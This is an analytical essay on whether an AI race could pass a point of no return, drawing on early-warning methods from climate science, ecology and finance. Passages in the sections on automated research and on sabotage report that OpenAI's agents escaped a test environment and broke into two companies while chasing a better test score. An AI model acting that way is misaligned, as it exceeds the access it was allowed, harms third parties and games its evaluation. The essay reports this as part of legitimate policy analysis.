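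There are more ordinary explanations for what looks like the start of a runaway. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes a similar point about Anthropic and publishes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show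 no such break, and METR has so far offered only a hypothesis for why.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought says he now expects full automation sooner than he did before. He also thinks a twofold speed-up from extra labour refutes the strongest version of the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research. But the shortage could still slow research later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

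Suppose the pessimists are right and r is well above 1. Racing would still not be irreversible for that reason alone, because r describes what happens if people keep the chips running. The loop needs electricity, hardware and a company that wants to go on. When OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into at least two other companies, OpenAI paused its model training, as Axios reports. As long as people control the systems, stopping is technically easy. (If they lost control, that would be irreversible in a different and worse way, whether or not anyone was still racing.)

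When research is faster, a company that stops alone falls further behind. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a company that pauses for three months gives its rivals time to become 1.4 times as efficient. If it doubles every month, they become eight times as efficient. Each company then has more reason to match what the others do, which brings the race closer to the point at which it becomes irreversible. Caution also no longer slows the race, because a three-month safety test puts a company much further behind than it used to. Companies could still avoid falling behind by stopping together, provided that each could check that the others had stopped.

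### Loss of verification

Outsiders can currently check quite a lot, because frontier AI needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An inspector who can find the buildings and meter their power has a good idea of who could be training what. The software improvements that drive automated research gradually make such inspections less informative, because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability.

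Suppose training a system with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips. If efficiency doubles every six months, about 100 chips would be enough after five years, and they would fit in an ordinary office building. If automated research cut the doubling time to a month, the same reduction would take ten months. For this reason, Forethought warns that rules based on computing power could quickly go out of date.

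An AI race could become locked in if nobody could verify an agreement to slow or pause it, because each party would have to assume that the others were continuing in secret. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wants a global mechanism for slowing or pausing frontier development that others can verify. Arms controllers had a similar problem from around 1970, when single missiles began to carry several warheads (a design called MIRV) and satellites could count the missiles but not the warheads.

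The most useful measure would be the smallest number of chips that can reproduce a given ability, tracked year by year. The closest existing estimate, cited by Forethought, is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. At those rates, the number of chips needed would take about four to twelve years to fall from 100,000 to 100. That range is too wide for planning a treaty, and the estimate predates most of the help that AI now gives researchers. Chip smuggling into China adds to the uncertainty.

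Nobody can make people forget an efficient method, so an agreement would need to inspect other things, perhaps by placing inspectors inside the companies. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's experience suggests such access can work, since METR reached conclusions about Anthropic and could publish them in outline. But Anthropic invited METR in. A rival government's inspectors would probably see less, and they couldn't visit undeclared sites.

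There is still a good argument that small hidden sites wouldn't matter much to a race. A race is about relative position, and when software gets a thousand times as efficient, the large sites benefit too, so whoever has 100,000 chips stays far ahead of whoever has 100. Davidson adds that some of the best algorithms may work only at large scale. The leaders would also still be visible. The argument is much weaker for abilities that are dangerous whoever has them, such as designing a pathogen. If a secret project could develop such an ability, a government might refuse any pause that did not cover small sites, even though those sites would never win a race.

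### The spread of capability to more racers

An agreement also gets harder to keep as more parties join it. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of complying for a year, regardless of what the others do. An agreement among five parties then has a 77% chance of surviving the year intact, and one among twenty has a 36% chance. In practice the parties watch one another, so one defection makes the next more likely, which is worse than the calculation assumes.

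Capability spreads when researchers change jobs, when companies distil one another's models, and above all when a developer publishes a model's weights. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them, whereas it could withdraw a service overnight. Axios lists open-weight models among the obstacles to a slowdown, on the grounds that they push advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control.

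Open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by roughly three to eight months. For an agreement, the size of this gap matters less than the number of followers, especially those that could continue if the leaders stopped. One could estimate how many could continue by counting the developers outside the largest companies that have trained a competitive model from scratch with their own chips and data.

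Wars can also spread capability. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, find that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that battlefield-tested AI is spreading. They use drones to show how fast a technique can spread outside armies. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. But Kempkey and colleagues note that such groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI. Frontier training runs are also much more expensive than drones.

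The cost of training is the main reason to doubt that spread is irreversible. Somebody who downloads last year's model can misuse it, but to compete they have to keep training new models, which takes money and chips that only a few companies and states have. If the leaders stopped publishing weights and limited distillation, many followers would fall behind, and the old copies would matter less as defences improved. The number of competitors may therefore still fall even though the copies are permanent, at least until loss of verification makes competitive training cheap.

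### Military dependence and secrecy

A government whose armed forces depend on AI might have to weaken its own defences to slow an AI race, while one that is only regulating the race can slow it at some cost to the economy. Military dependence would also give a government a reason to keep its progress secret, so its rivals would have to guess how far it had got.

Fear drives the race, even if no state wants war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states look after their relative strength because they have no higher authority to protect them and can't be sure of help. It warns that very capable AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by revealing where its rivals' nuclear submarines are. A state that believed its rival could gain this monopoly could hardly accept being second, even if it would prefer that nobody built such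 AI.

Secrecy then weakens several restoring forces, because the public can't object to risks it doesn't know about and researchers can't learn from unreported accidents. Commercial secrecy already has some of this effect. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report and described the redactions as protecting information that could help other developers. A defence ministry would presumably redact more.

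Small wars could deepen states' dependence on AI. Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighting adds time pressure and favours whichever system is ready first, so a state may deploy AI hastily and then build its procedures around it. They consider this one of their more speculative claims. They also report 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so there are many opportunities for this to happen.

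A useful measurement would be how many military tasks people could still do within, say, a week if the AI systems went down. Armies could test this by running exercises without AI, as they sometimes do without satellite navigation. The results would probably stay secret, so the public has to judge dependence from spending. Scharre estimates that AI took roughly 1% of the US defence budget in 2025, which suggests that dependence was still limited. Budgets may understate it, though, because inexpensive software can still become indispensable.

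Military dependence on AI also need not lock in a race. Commanders want weapons that behave predictably, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, so unreliable AI could put them off. State involvement can also restrain companies. After Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A state that controls access to the most capable systems for its own security has at least some of the means to slow their development. Undoing military dependence would be slow and expensive, because a state would have to keep older systems in working order and persuade a rival to do the same, but there is no obvious physical obstacle.

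### Financial commitment

According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on hopes for AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those same shares. A slowdown in AI would reduce pensions as well as companies' profits. Legislators might then reject a limit they would have accepted when the industry was small, which is a version of Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI makes too much money for anyone to slow it. Anthropic's share offering, planned for early November, could be the largest in history, according to Chan and Huamani, and would add many more people who could lose money in a slowdown.

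The cost of an AI race ought to restrain it. Investors who doubt they will get their money back ask for better terms or invest elsewhere, and the company has to slow down. Financial commitment would lock in a race if this restraint failed, for instance because investors kept putting in money to protect their earlier investments, or because a government promised to cover their losses.

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026, which shows at least that investors can still change their minds. It doesn't show that their doubts slow the race. Companies arrange the money for a data centre long before they finish building it, so any effect on spending would take time to appear. A company short of money may even work faster, because it needs something to show investors before its next round of funding.

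The fall could eventually help to show whether the race has hysteresis. If investors' pressure stays lower through 2027 and companies still cut their testing times as much as before, that would be some evidence that it does. To check this, somebody would have to record testing times, staffing and share prices for a couple of years. It would also help to know how much of the companies' future spending is under contracts they can't cancel, since those commitments remain even if share prices fall.

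Of the six changes, this one seems the least likely to be irreversible. Investors have lost enormous sums before, including on much of the telephone and fibre network that companies built in the 1990s, but the cables stayed in the ground and others bought them cheaply. A crash in AI could likewise leave a large stock of cheap chips, so it would not necessarily end the race.

### Sabotage between rivals

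Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to hold the race back. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The researchers call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the AI powers' situation.

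An actual attack could instead help lock in the race. The victim would have reasons to retaliate, move its computing somewhere its rival couldn't find, and expel any foreign inspectors. Both sides would then know less about each other and have more reason to assume the worst. The trust needed to reverse the race could be lost within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence by threat of attack needs care. They recommend that states say clearly how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. Without clear limits on what would provoke an attack, the threat may not deter anyone.

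Accidents add to the danger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to get a better score on a test. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone, and it admitted what they had done. Both victims were private companies. If a similar accident happened between an American and a Chinese developer during a crisis, the victim might well take it for sabotage and dismiss an honest explanation as an excuse.

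Developers' reactions to the threat of attack are a better measure than the number of attacks, because they are easier to see. Attackers hide what they do, and victims often prefer not to admit it. If developers began to put data centres underground, split them into small sites or withdraw access from outside evaluators, that would suggest they expected attacks, even if none had come to light.

But rivals can still reach an agreement after sabotage. Around 2010, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Five years later, Iran and six other powers signed an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The inspectors had something large to inspect, which might not be true of AI after an attack had driven its development into secrecy.

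### How one change could bring on another

The six changes could lock in the race together, even if none would by itself. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The "decisive" way is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the "accumulative" way, lesser harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption build up and worsen one another. They weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

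She writes about existential risk in general, but restoring forces in a race could wear away in the same way. Suppose rivals respond to each unit of extra effort with 0.6 of a unit, like the tables in the noisy restaurant. A shock of one unit then grows to 2.5 units. If one of the six changes adds 0.1 to the response, the same shock grows to 3.3 units. A second such change raises that to 5, and a third to 10. A fourth brings the response to one, and the race escalates without limit. The fourth change is no bigger than the others, so there would be little point in asking which of them locked in the race, and someone watching only for one dramatic change would miss the lock-in.

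The six changes could also trigger one another. Automated research makes software more efficient, which reduces the number of chips that a competitive project needs. That weakens verification and allows more developers to compete. Governments that can no longer tell who is ahead have more reason to keep their own work secret and to consider sabotage. An attack would lead projects to hide their computing, making verification even harder. Money could also play a part at several points. For example, if a crash threatened a large developer, a government might rescue it for national security reasons and end up depending on it.

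An accumulative account is weak in that it fits almost any sequence of events after the fact. Kasirzadeh illustrates hers with a hypothetical scenario, which can show that such a collapse is coherent but not that it is likely. Changes can also offset each other. A crash would leave less money for automated research, and a frightening act of sabotage might lead governments to negotiate. The account does support watching the six changes together and paying particular attention to any that makes several others worse.

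The following ranking starts with the change that would be hardest to undo. The order is a judgement, and the middle places are close.

| Change | Who could undo it | What would remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of verification | Rival governments together, if someone invents new ways to inspect | Efficient methods that anyone can use |
| Spread to more racers | Whoever controls chips and new weights | Every copy already published |
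| Sabotage between rivals | The governments involved, over years | Distrust and hidden data centres |
| Military dependence and secrecy | Each government, if it trusts its rivals to follow | Plans and weapons designed around AI |
| Automated AI research | The few leading developers together, within days | Better software and a faster restart |
| Financial commitment | Investors, within months | Cheap chips and finished buildings |

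Loss of verification ranks first because every joint remedy depends on the parties being able to check each other's compliance. Automated research ranks near the bottom, although it frightens people most, because a handful of companies could stop it if they agreed to. But they would have to agree while verification still worked, and automated research would also weaken verification fastest.

The published measurements cover the bottom of the table much better than the top. Share prices are updated every second, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on their own progress. The top row has only an estimate of efficiency that ends in 2023. A government that could pay for one new measurement should probably find out, every few months, how few chips it takes to reproduce the previous year's best model.

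## Warning signals in data: methods from climate science and ecology

Watching six changes one at a time works only if they are the right six. Climate scientists and ecologists have a method that in principle doesn't require knowing what drives a system towards its threshold. They measure how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, because some systems recover more slowly as they near a tipping point. This is called *critical slowing down*. In the noisy restaurant, a visitor could time how long the room takes to quieten after somebody drops a tray, and would learn more about the threshold from that than from how loud the room is.

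### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Richardson's arms race model shows the mechanism. Suppose a scare pushes both countries' arms a little above the level at which they would settle. With a = 0.4 and k = 0.3, fatigue removes 0.4 of each unit of excess in a year and reaction to the rival adds 0.3 back, so the excess shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a year. The recovery time, in which the excess falls by 63%, is 1/0.1, or 10 years. If k rises to 0.38, the excess shrinks at only 0.02 a year, and recovery takes 50 years. At the threshold, k = 0.4, the excess doesn't shrink.

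Researchers can detect slow recovery without waiting for a big scare, because small disturbances hit real systems all the time. One sign of slow recovery is higher *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. When k is 0.3, 90.5% of any excess in the two countries' combined arms remains a year later, so the year-to-year autocorrelation is 0.905. When k is 0.38, 98% remains, and the autocorrelation is 0.980.

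The other trace is higher *variance*, the average squared distance from the settled level. Disturbances last longer, so new ones pile up on old ones. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) uses a formula for such systems in which the variance equals the amount a year's disturbances add, divided by twice the recovery rate. That makes it 5 times the yearly amount at k = 0.3 and 25 times at k = 0.38. But variance also rises when the disturbances get bigger. If they doubled in size, the variance would quadruple with no change in k, while the autocorrelation would stay the same, so analysts usually want to see both rise together.

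### How an analyst looks for it

Most records have a trend, which an analyst has to remove first. For instance, as k goes from 0.3 to 0.38, the level at which each country's arms would settle rises from 10 to 50. To remove the trend, the analyst fits a smooth curve to the record and subtracts it, which is called *detrending*. The analyst then chooses a window, perhaps half the length of the record, and computes the autocorrelation and variance of the remaining data inside it. The analyst repeats this calculation, moving the window forward one step each time, until the window reaches the end of the record. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* is a widely used guide to the procedure.

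To judge whether the results rise over time, most analysts use Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If four successive windows have autocorrelations of 0.50, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.60, the later value is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

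Tau can be high by chance, because neighbouring windows share most of their data. When Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable system, its autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7, while a simulation of the same system on its way to collapse gave a tau of −0.15. The analyst therefore needs to know how high tau gets when no collapse is approaching. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) made 100 artificial records with the same variance and the same mix of fast and slow swings as the original record, but randomised the timing of the swings. They counted a rise as a signal only if its tau was higher than in 97.5% of the artificial records.

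The choice of window length and smoothing curve leaves much room for error. Researchers have used windows of half, a quarter and a twentieth of the record. A curve that is too stiff leaves in part of the trend, which then looks like autocorrelation, while one that is too flexible removes the slow swings the analyst wants to find. If an arms race takes 50 years to recover from a shock, a single scare can keep arms above their settled level for decades, and subtracting a curve that bends every 20 years would remove most of that effect as if it were trend.

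### How long a record it takes

The main practical problem is the length of the record needed. If λ is the recovery rate and T is the record's length in years, the typical error in an estimate of λ is about √(2λ/T). Suppose an analyst knows that λ is normally 0.1 and wants to notice if it has fallen to 0.02. For that difference of 0.08 to be twice the typical error, T has to be about 125 years. If the analyst doesn't know the normal rate and has to compare an earlier stretch of the record with a later one, each stretch has to be about 150 years long.

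The formula does not include the number of measurements. Once an analyst measures several times per recovery, measuring more often adds almost nothing, because the extra values repeat information already in their neighbours. It is the number of recoveries in the record that matters. Van der Bolt and colleagues give the example of a person standing still, who corrects their balance about three times a second. A 30-second recording is long enough to judge how steady they are, and equipment that measures a thousand times a second is unnecessary.

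The 125 years equal 12.5 recovery times of the undisturbed race, so a system that normally recovers in six months would still need a record of about six years. The value of k also has to stay roughly constant while the analyst collects that record. If k rose by 0.01 a year from 0.3, the race would reach its threshold in ten years, long before the analyst had enough data to detect that the threshold was near.

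Van der Bolt and colleagues tested warning signals in simulations of an overharvested population, each with 2,500 data points before the collapse. Roughly 90% of runs gave a significant signal when the population responded quickly, but only about 40% did when it responded five times more slowly. The signal appeared in every run when harvesting increased slowly, but in only 60% to 68% of runs when it increased eight times as fast.

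Slow systems at least give people longer to reverse the change after the threshold has passed, according to the overshoot rule. A fast system leaves less time to act but provides more evidence. For example, if racing intensity normally recovered from disturbances in two weeks, six months of data might be enough to detect a fivefold slowing in recovery.

### The record in lakes, seas and laboratories

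Warning signals have worked best in experiments. Ecologists changed the number of predators in a whole lake, and variance and autocorrelation rose before the lake's food web shifted. In a laboratory, Drake and Griffen pushed populations of water fleas towards extinction. In one tank, which Boettiger and Hastings reanalysed, the variance rose with a tau of 0.72 over 16 measurements, but the autocorrelation showed no trend. In both experiments, the researchers could compare the populations under stress with others they left alone, which is rarely possible outside experiments.

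Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that had applied warning signals to real data, 12% of them in the social sciences. Of these papers, 67.8% reported success and only 3.4% reported failure. The reviewers call for caution because most of the papers looked back at a tipping point that was already known, and because journals prefer positive results.

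Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, didn't select for known collapses. They took 126 long-term records of 55 kinds of aquatic life, from plankton to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records were 39 years long on average. The researchers looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed significantly, and checked whether variance or autocorrelation had risen in the ten years before. They sorted every case into one of three groups:

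| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning followed by a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Warning with no turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point with no warning | 38% | 40% |
| Number of cases | 170 | 152 |

By these figures, about one variance warning in seven came before a turning point, and about one turning point in five had such a warning. Autocorrelation warnings did slightly better. The timing of warnings and turning points was linked more closely than chance would explain in only two of the 35 records with turning points.

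This test is somewhat unfair, because a turning point in one species' numbers need not be a tipping point, and the theory doesn't predict warning signals before an ordinary change of trend. But studies of more dramatic changes are not much more encouraging. Gsell and colleagues (2016) tried four indicators on five freshwater systems that had undergone sudden, persistent shifts with well-understood causes. According to the magazine Resource (2017), they found signs of a coming shift in some cases, but the signs were ambiguous. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found few critical transitions, which would explain many of the method's failures.

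Boettiger and Hastings tested how often the indicators would work under favourable conditions, using simulated systems that had the right kind of tipping point. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of stable systems would trigger it. At that threshold, rising variance detected 25% of collapses in a simulated population, but only about 5% in systems modelled on water fleas and on an ancient ice age, which is no better than chance. Detecting 90% of collapses in the water-flea system would have meant false alarms in 81% of stable systems. A different method, which compares how well models with and without an approaching tipping point explain the data, detected 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses in the three systems at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The 100% was for the ice-age record, which had the most data.

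Boettiger and Hastings also object that researchers have mostly tested the indicators on systems already known to be heading for a transition, so the tests don't measure how often the indicators give false alarms. Choosing systems this way can even create a signal. Suppose that ten of a thousand equally stable lakes tip because of a chance run of bad years. Each of the ten drifted in one direction for a while just before tipping, so its record shows high variance and autocorrelation. Someone studying only those ten would conclude that warnings come before collapses, although the lakes had not become any less stable. Boettiger and Hastings called this the prosecutor's fallacy in another paper that year. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about AI from famous races that ran out of control.

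Marten Scheffer, one of the ecologists who popularized the method, now claims less for it. He told Resource that nobody can predict a shift, because chance also plays a part, but that one can measure whether a system is losing or gaining vitality. He now prefers the term "indicators of resilience" to "early warning signals". This narrower claim seems about right, and it is still useful to know how resilient a lake or forest is, especially when one can compare it with others.

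### Signals with no tipping point behind them

Some false alarms are systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated twelve simple patterns of growth and decay, none of which can tip, with two kinds of random noise. In 11 of the 24 combinations, variance and autocorrelation both rose as if a tipping point were near. Exponential growth was one of the patterns that produced these false signals, which matters for AI because many of its statistics grow exponentially. Detrending removed all the false signals in the simulations and the one in the real record of global surface temperature. Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether it might remove genuine signals too.

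Detrending doesn't prevent false alarms when recovery really does slow but there is no tipping point. For example, the lake model from the section on irreversibility describes a reversible race that never jumps when r = 1.5. Yet as outside pressure rises from 0.10 to about 0.20, the recovery time rises from 1.6 time units to about 39, then falls as the pressure rises further. An analyst who saw only the increase in recovery time would reasonably expect a tipping point. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, found the same problem in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. They ran it once with strong feedback, so that it tipped, and once with weak feedback, so that it changed smoothly and reversibly. The warning indicators rose significantly in both runs.

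Changes in how people collect data can also produce a signal. Rietkerk and colleagues show that filling gaps between measurements smooths the early part of a record, where measurements are sparse, so the variance appears to rise as measurements become more frequent. Averaging over a growing number of separate records lowers the variance but raises the autocorrelation. A single large shock can also produce a signal. In a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include a huge volcanic eruption in 1257, autocorrelation seemed to rise significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%. Neither result was significant after the researchers allowed for neighbouring places having similar weather.

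Variance and autocorrelation can even fall as a transition approaches, making the system look safer than before. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models in which this happens because the range of conditions from which the system can recover narrows while the forces pulling it back get stronger.

### Slow change, shocks and change that is too fast

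Critical slowing down occurs in only one kind of tipping, *bifurcation tipping*, in which conditions change slowly until the system's current state no longer exists. In *noise-induced tipping*, a random shock throws the system out of a state that was still stable. In *rate-induced tipping*, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, although the same change would not have tipped it if it had happened slowly.

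Slow change gives warning of a tipping point, at least in theory. In the lake model with r = 1.8, the calm race takes 1.8 time units to recover from a small disturbance at a pressure of 0.10, and 8.5 at a pressure of 0.15, just below the tipping point.

No statistic can predict when a shock will come, but slow recovery can show that a system has become vulnerable to one. At a pressure of 0.10, a sudden shock has to push the calm race's intensity from 0.13 past 0.77 before it keeps rising to the high level by itself. At 0.15, a shock a fifth as large is enough, pushing intensity from 0.29 past 0.42. Real systems often tip this way, with slow change weakening them until an ordinary shock is enough. In an AI race, that shock could be an act of sabotage between rivals.

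Change that is too fast can push a system past a threshold without its recovery slowing first. Suppose regulators update safety rules to keep up with a technology, and their recovery time after falling behind is half a year. The rules trail by half a unit if the technology moves one unit a year, and by a whole unit if it moves two. If companies stop taking the rules seriously once the gap exceeds 0.8 units, the slower pace is safe indefinitely and the faster one isn't. The recovery time is the same at both paces, so an analyst has no slowing to detect.

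Researchers disagree about whether warning signals can anticipate rate-induced tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues say they can't, while Dakos and colleagues say this kind of tipping could show some warning. Both may be right about different systems. If the forces pulling a system back weaken as it falls behind, recovery should slow a little before it tips, though perhaps too late to be useful. Automated AI research is the most obvious way an AI race could tip because change is too fast, so it would be unwise to count on a warning there.

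### The dispute over dating a collapse

Even a genuine signal may not show when the threshold will be crossed. In the best-known attempt to estimate a date, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen fitted the simplest model with a tipping point to a climate record in 2023 and warned of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times from historical data.

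The method for dating a tipping point relies on a result about the most common kind, in which a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish. Near such a point, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance. Suppose the rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 over ten years while conditions change steadily. Its square falls from 0.16 to 0.04, or 0.012 a year, so the tipping point would be another 3.3 years away. But in Richardson's model the recovery rate itself is proportional to the distance, so the same data would put the threshold another ten years away. The data fit both dates equally well, so choosing between them requires knowing which kind of system it is.

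*Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) shows that the date can be wrong even when the kind of tipping point is right. In a simulated system with one variable, the threshold came at time 420, but an extrapolation from the first half of the data put it at about 390, because the rule about squares holds only near the threshold. In a system with two variables, x and y, the estimate depended on which quantity was tracked. Using x gave a good date if the data came from close enough to the threshold. Using y gave a date far too late, and using x minus y gave no sign of tipping until it was too late. Ben-Yami and her colleagues therefore seem to have the stronger argument about dates. That doesn't mean the circulation is safe, and Rietkerk and colleagues, who share their doubts about the signals, state that uncertainty is no reason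 to delay cutting emissions.

### Choosing what to watch

Near a tipping point, a system with many variables slows down in only one particular combination of them. Measurements that miss this combination may not show the slowdown. Lohmann and Gottwald tested a way to find the right combination on a global ocean model with almost a million variables. They ran the model for 33,000 years at each of four levels of meltwater, the last one just short of the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and summarised its state in 83 quantities, such as the average saltiness of each deep basin.

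Their method, called a diffusion map, links each moment in the record to the moments most like it and finds the pattern that takes longest to fade. Close to the collapse, this pattern was a cooling and freshening of the deep North and tropical Atlantic. Between the lowest and highest levels of meltwater, the variance of deep North Atlantic saltiness increased 12-fold, and that of the whole pattern 21-fold. Other quantities, such as the density of the deep South Atlantic, showed no continuing rise. The method's weakness is that it picked out the right pattern only when the model was already quite close to tipping. Further away, it picked out a harmless slow pattern in the Southern Ocean.

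Richardson's model has the same problem in a simpler form. As k rises, the two countries' *combined* arms recover more slowly, but the *gap* between them recovers faster. When one country is ahead, its own fatigue and its rival's reaction both close the gap, at a rate of a + k. As k goes from 0.3 to 0.38, the gap's recovery time falls from 1.43 years to 1.28, and its year-to-year autocorrelation falls from 0.50 to 0.46. Somebody who watched only the gap would think the race was becoming more stable.

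Much of the public discussion of AI focuses on the gap between rivals, such as how many days the best Chinese model is behind the best American one. The gap is useful for other purposes, but a lead that closes faster and faster could mean that rivals are responding more strongly to each other. Researchers looking for slowing should instead track the rivals' combined effort, or something they all do at the same time, such as cutting the time spent on safety tests.

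### What carries over to an AI race

If the AI race began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, there are only four years of data. The data must cover about 12.5 recovery times to reveal even a fivefold slowing of recovery, so the method could work only if racing intensity normally recovers from a small shock in less than four months. That is possible, since AI companies react quickly. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the analyst knows the normal recovery rate, that conditions stayed steady, and that somebody measured racing intensity throughout.

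There is also only one AI race to study. The water flea experimenters had other tanks for comparison, and an ecologist can at least rank a thousand similar forests. AI companies are poor substitutes for separate cases because they respond to one another as parts of a single system, so their records would tend to rise and fall together.

The trends are an even bigger obstacle. Detrending worked for Jäger and Füllsack because their curves were smooth, but AI statistics sometimes change pace abruptly, as OpenAI's pretraining loss did in early 2026. A smooth curve fitted to such data rounds off the bend and leaves a long run of values on one side of the curve, which looks just like rising autocorrelation. Companies also publish more about their safety work than they did in 2023, partly because California now requires it, so any index built from those publications would have the same defect as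 a climate record with a growing number of measuring stations.

Finally, large shocks come every few months. DeepSeek's R1, the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the fall in AI shares all came within two years. The statistical method relies on many small disturbances around a steady level, so each of these shocks can distort its results, as a volcanic eruption can in climate data.

A rise in variance and autocorrelation would be very weak evidence that an AI race was near its threshold. The absence of a rise would be even weaker evidence that the race was safe, because a shock or rapid change could tip it without its first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. A government would probably struggle to justify an expensive measure on either basis.

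The idea behind the statistics could still be useful, because large shocks allow a more direct test. As Dakos and colleagues note, the most direct way to detect slowing is to time the recovery from a clear disturbance, but such disturbances are rare in nature. They are common in AI. Suppose a surprise release leads rival companies to cut their safety testing from 90 days to 45, and half of the cut is restored after two months. If the same recovery takes four months after the second surprise and eight after the third, the forces that restore caution are halving each time. Three episodes prove little, but a change that large would stand out from ordinary variation without a century of data.

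This works only if there is a normal level to return to. Some shocks change that level permanently, as o1 did when every competitor learned from it that reasoning models work. After such a shock, a failure to return wouldn't necessarily mean that the race was losing its restoring forces. A test would have to concentrate on shocks that don't reveal a new method, such as a rival's unexpectedly early launch or a sudden loss of funding. The companies already know when they started and finished testing each model, so the main difficulty would be persuading them to share the dates.

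## Setting alarm levels: methods from finance and intelligence

Suppose the companies did share those dates, and the time they took to restore safety testing after a surprise had doubled from two months to four. Somebody would still have to decide whether that was enough to act on. Nobody understands an AI race well enough to work out how close the threshold is. Economists who try to predict currency crises don't have a reliable theory either. Since the 1990s, many of them have set alarm levels by counting how often an alarm at each possible level would have been right in the past.

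### Counting hits and false alarms

*Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart) proposed the best-known way to set alarm levels, which economists call the signals approach. It tracks *indicators*, measurable quantities that may signal that a threshold is near. *Are Currency Crises Predictable* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) explains how the approach works and tests it.

An analyst first defines a crisis, here a month in which a country's currency falls and its foreign reserves shrink so much that an index of the two exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations. The analyst then chooses a horizon, here 24 months, and counts a warning as correct if a crisis follows within that time. For an AI race, the horizon would have to be at least as long as the *lead time*, the time needed to decide on a measure, agree on it and put it into effect.

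Kaminsky and her colleagues used 15 indicators, such as exports, bank deposits and how overvalued the currency was. Each needs a cut-off. Credit growth of 20% a year may be normal in one country and alarming in another, so the cut-off is a percentile of each country's own history. With a cut-off of 80, for example, credit growth gives a signal whenever it is in the highest fifth of that country's values. To choose the percentile, the analyst tries many and works out the *noise-to-signal ratio* for each:

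(false alarms ÷ all months with no crisis ahead) ÷ (correct alarms ÷ all months with a crisis ahead)

The analyst keeps the percentile with the lowest ratio. A ratio of one means the indicator gives a signal as often when no crisis is coming as when one is, so it is useless.

In data from 23 countries up to April 1995, an overvalued currency had a ratio of 0.25, the best of the 15 indicators. Eight indicators had ratios below one, while share prices, at 1.59, were worse than useless. An overvalued currency was also the best monthly indicator of banking crises. Kaminsky and Reinhart found in 1999 that banking trouble usually came before a currency crisis, which then made the banking trouble worse.

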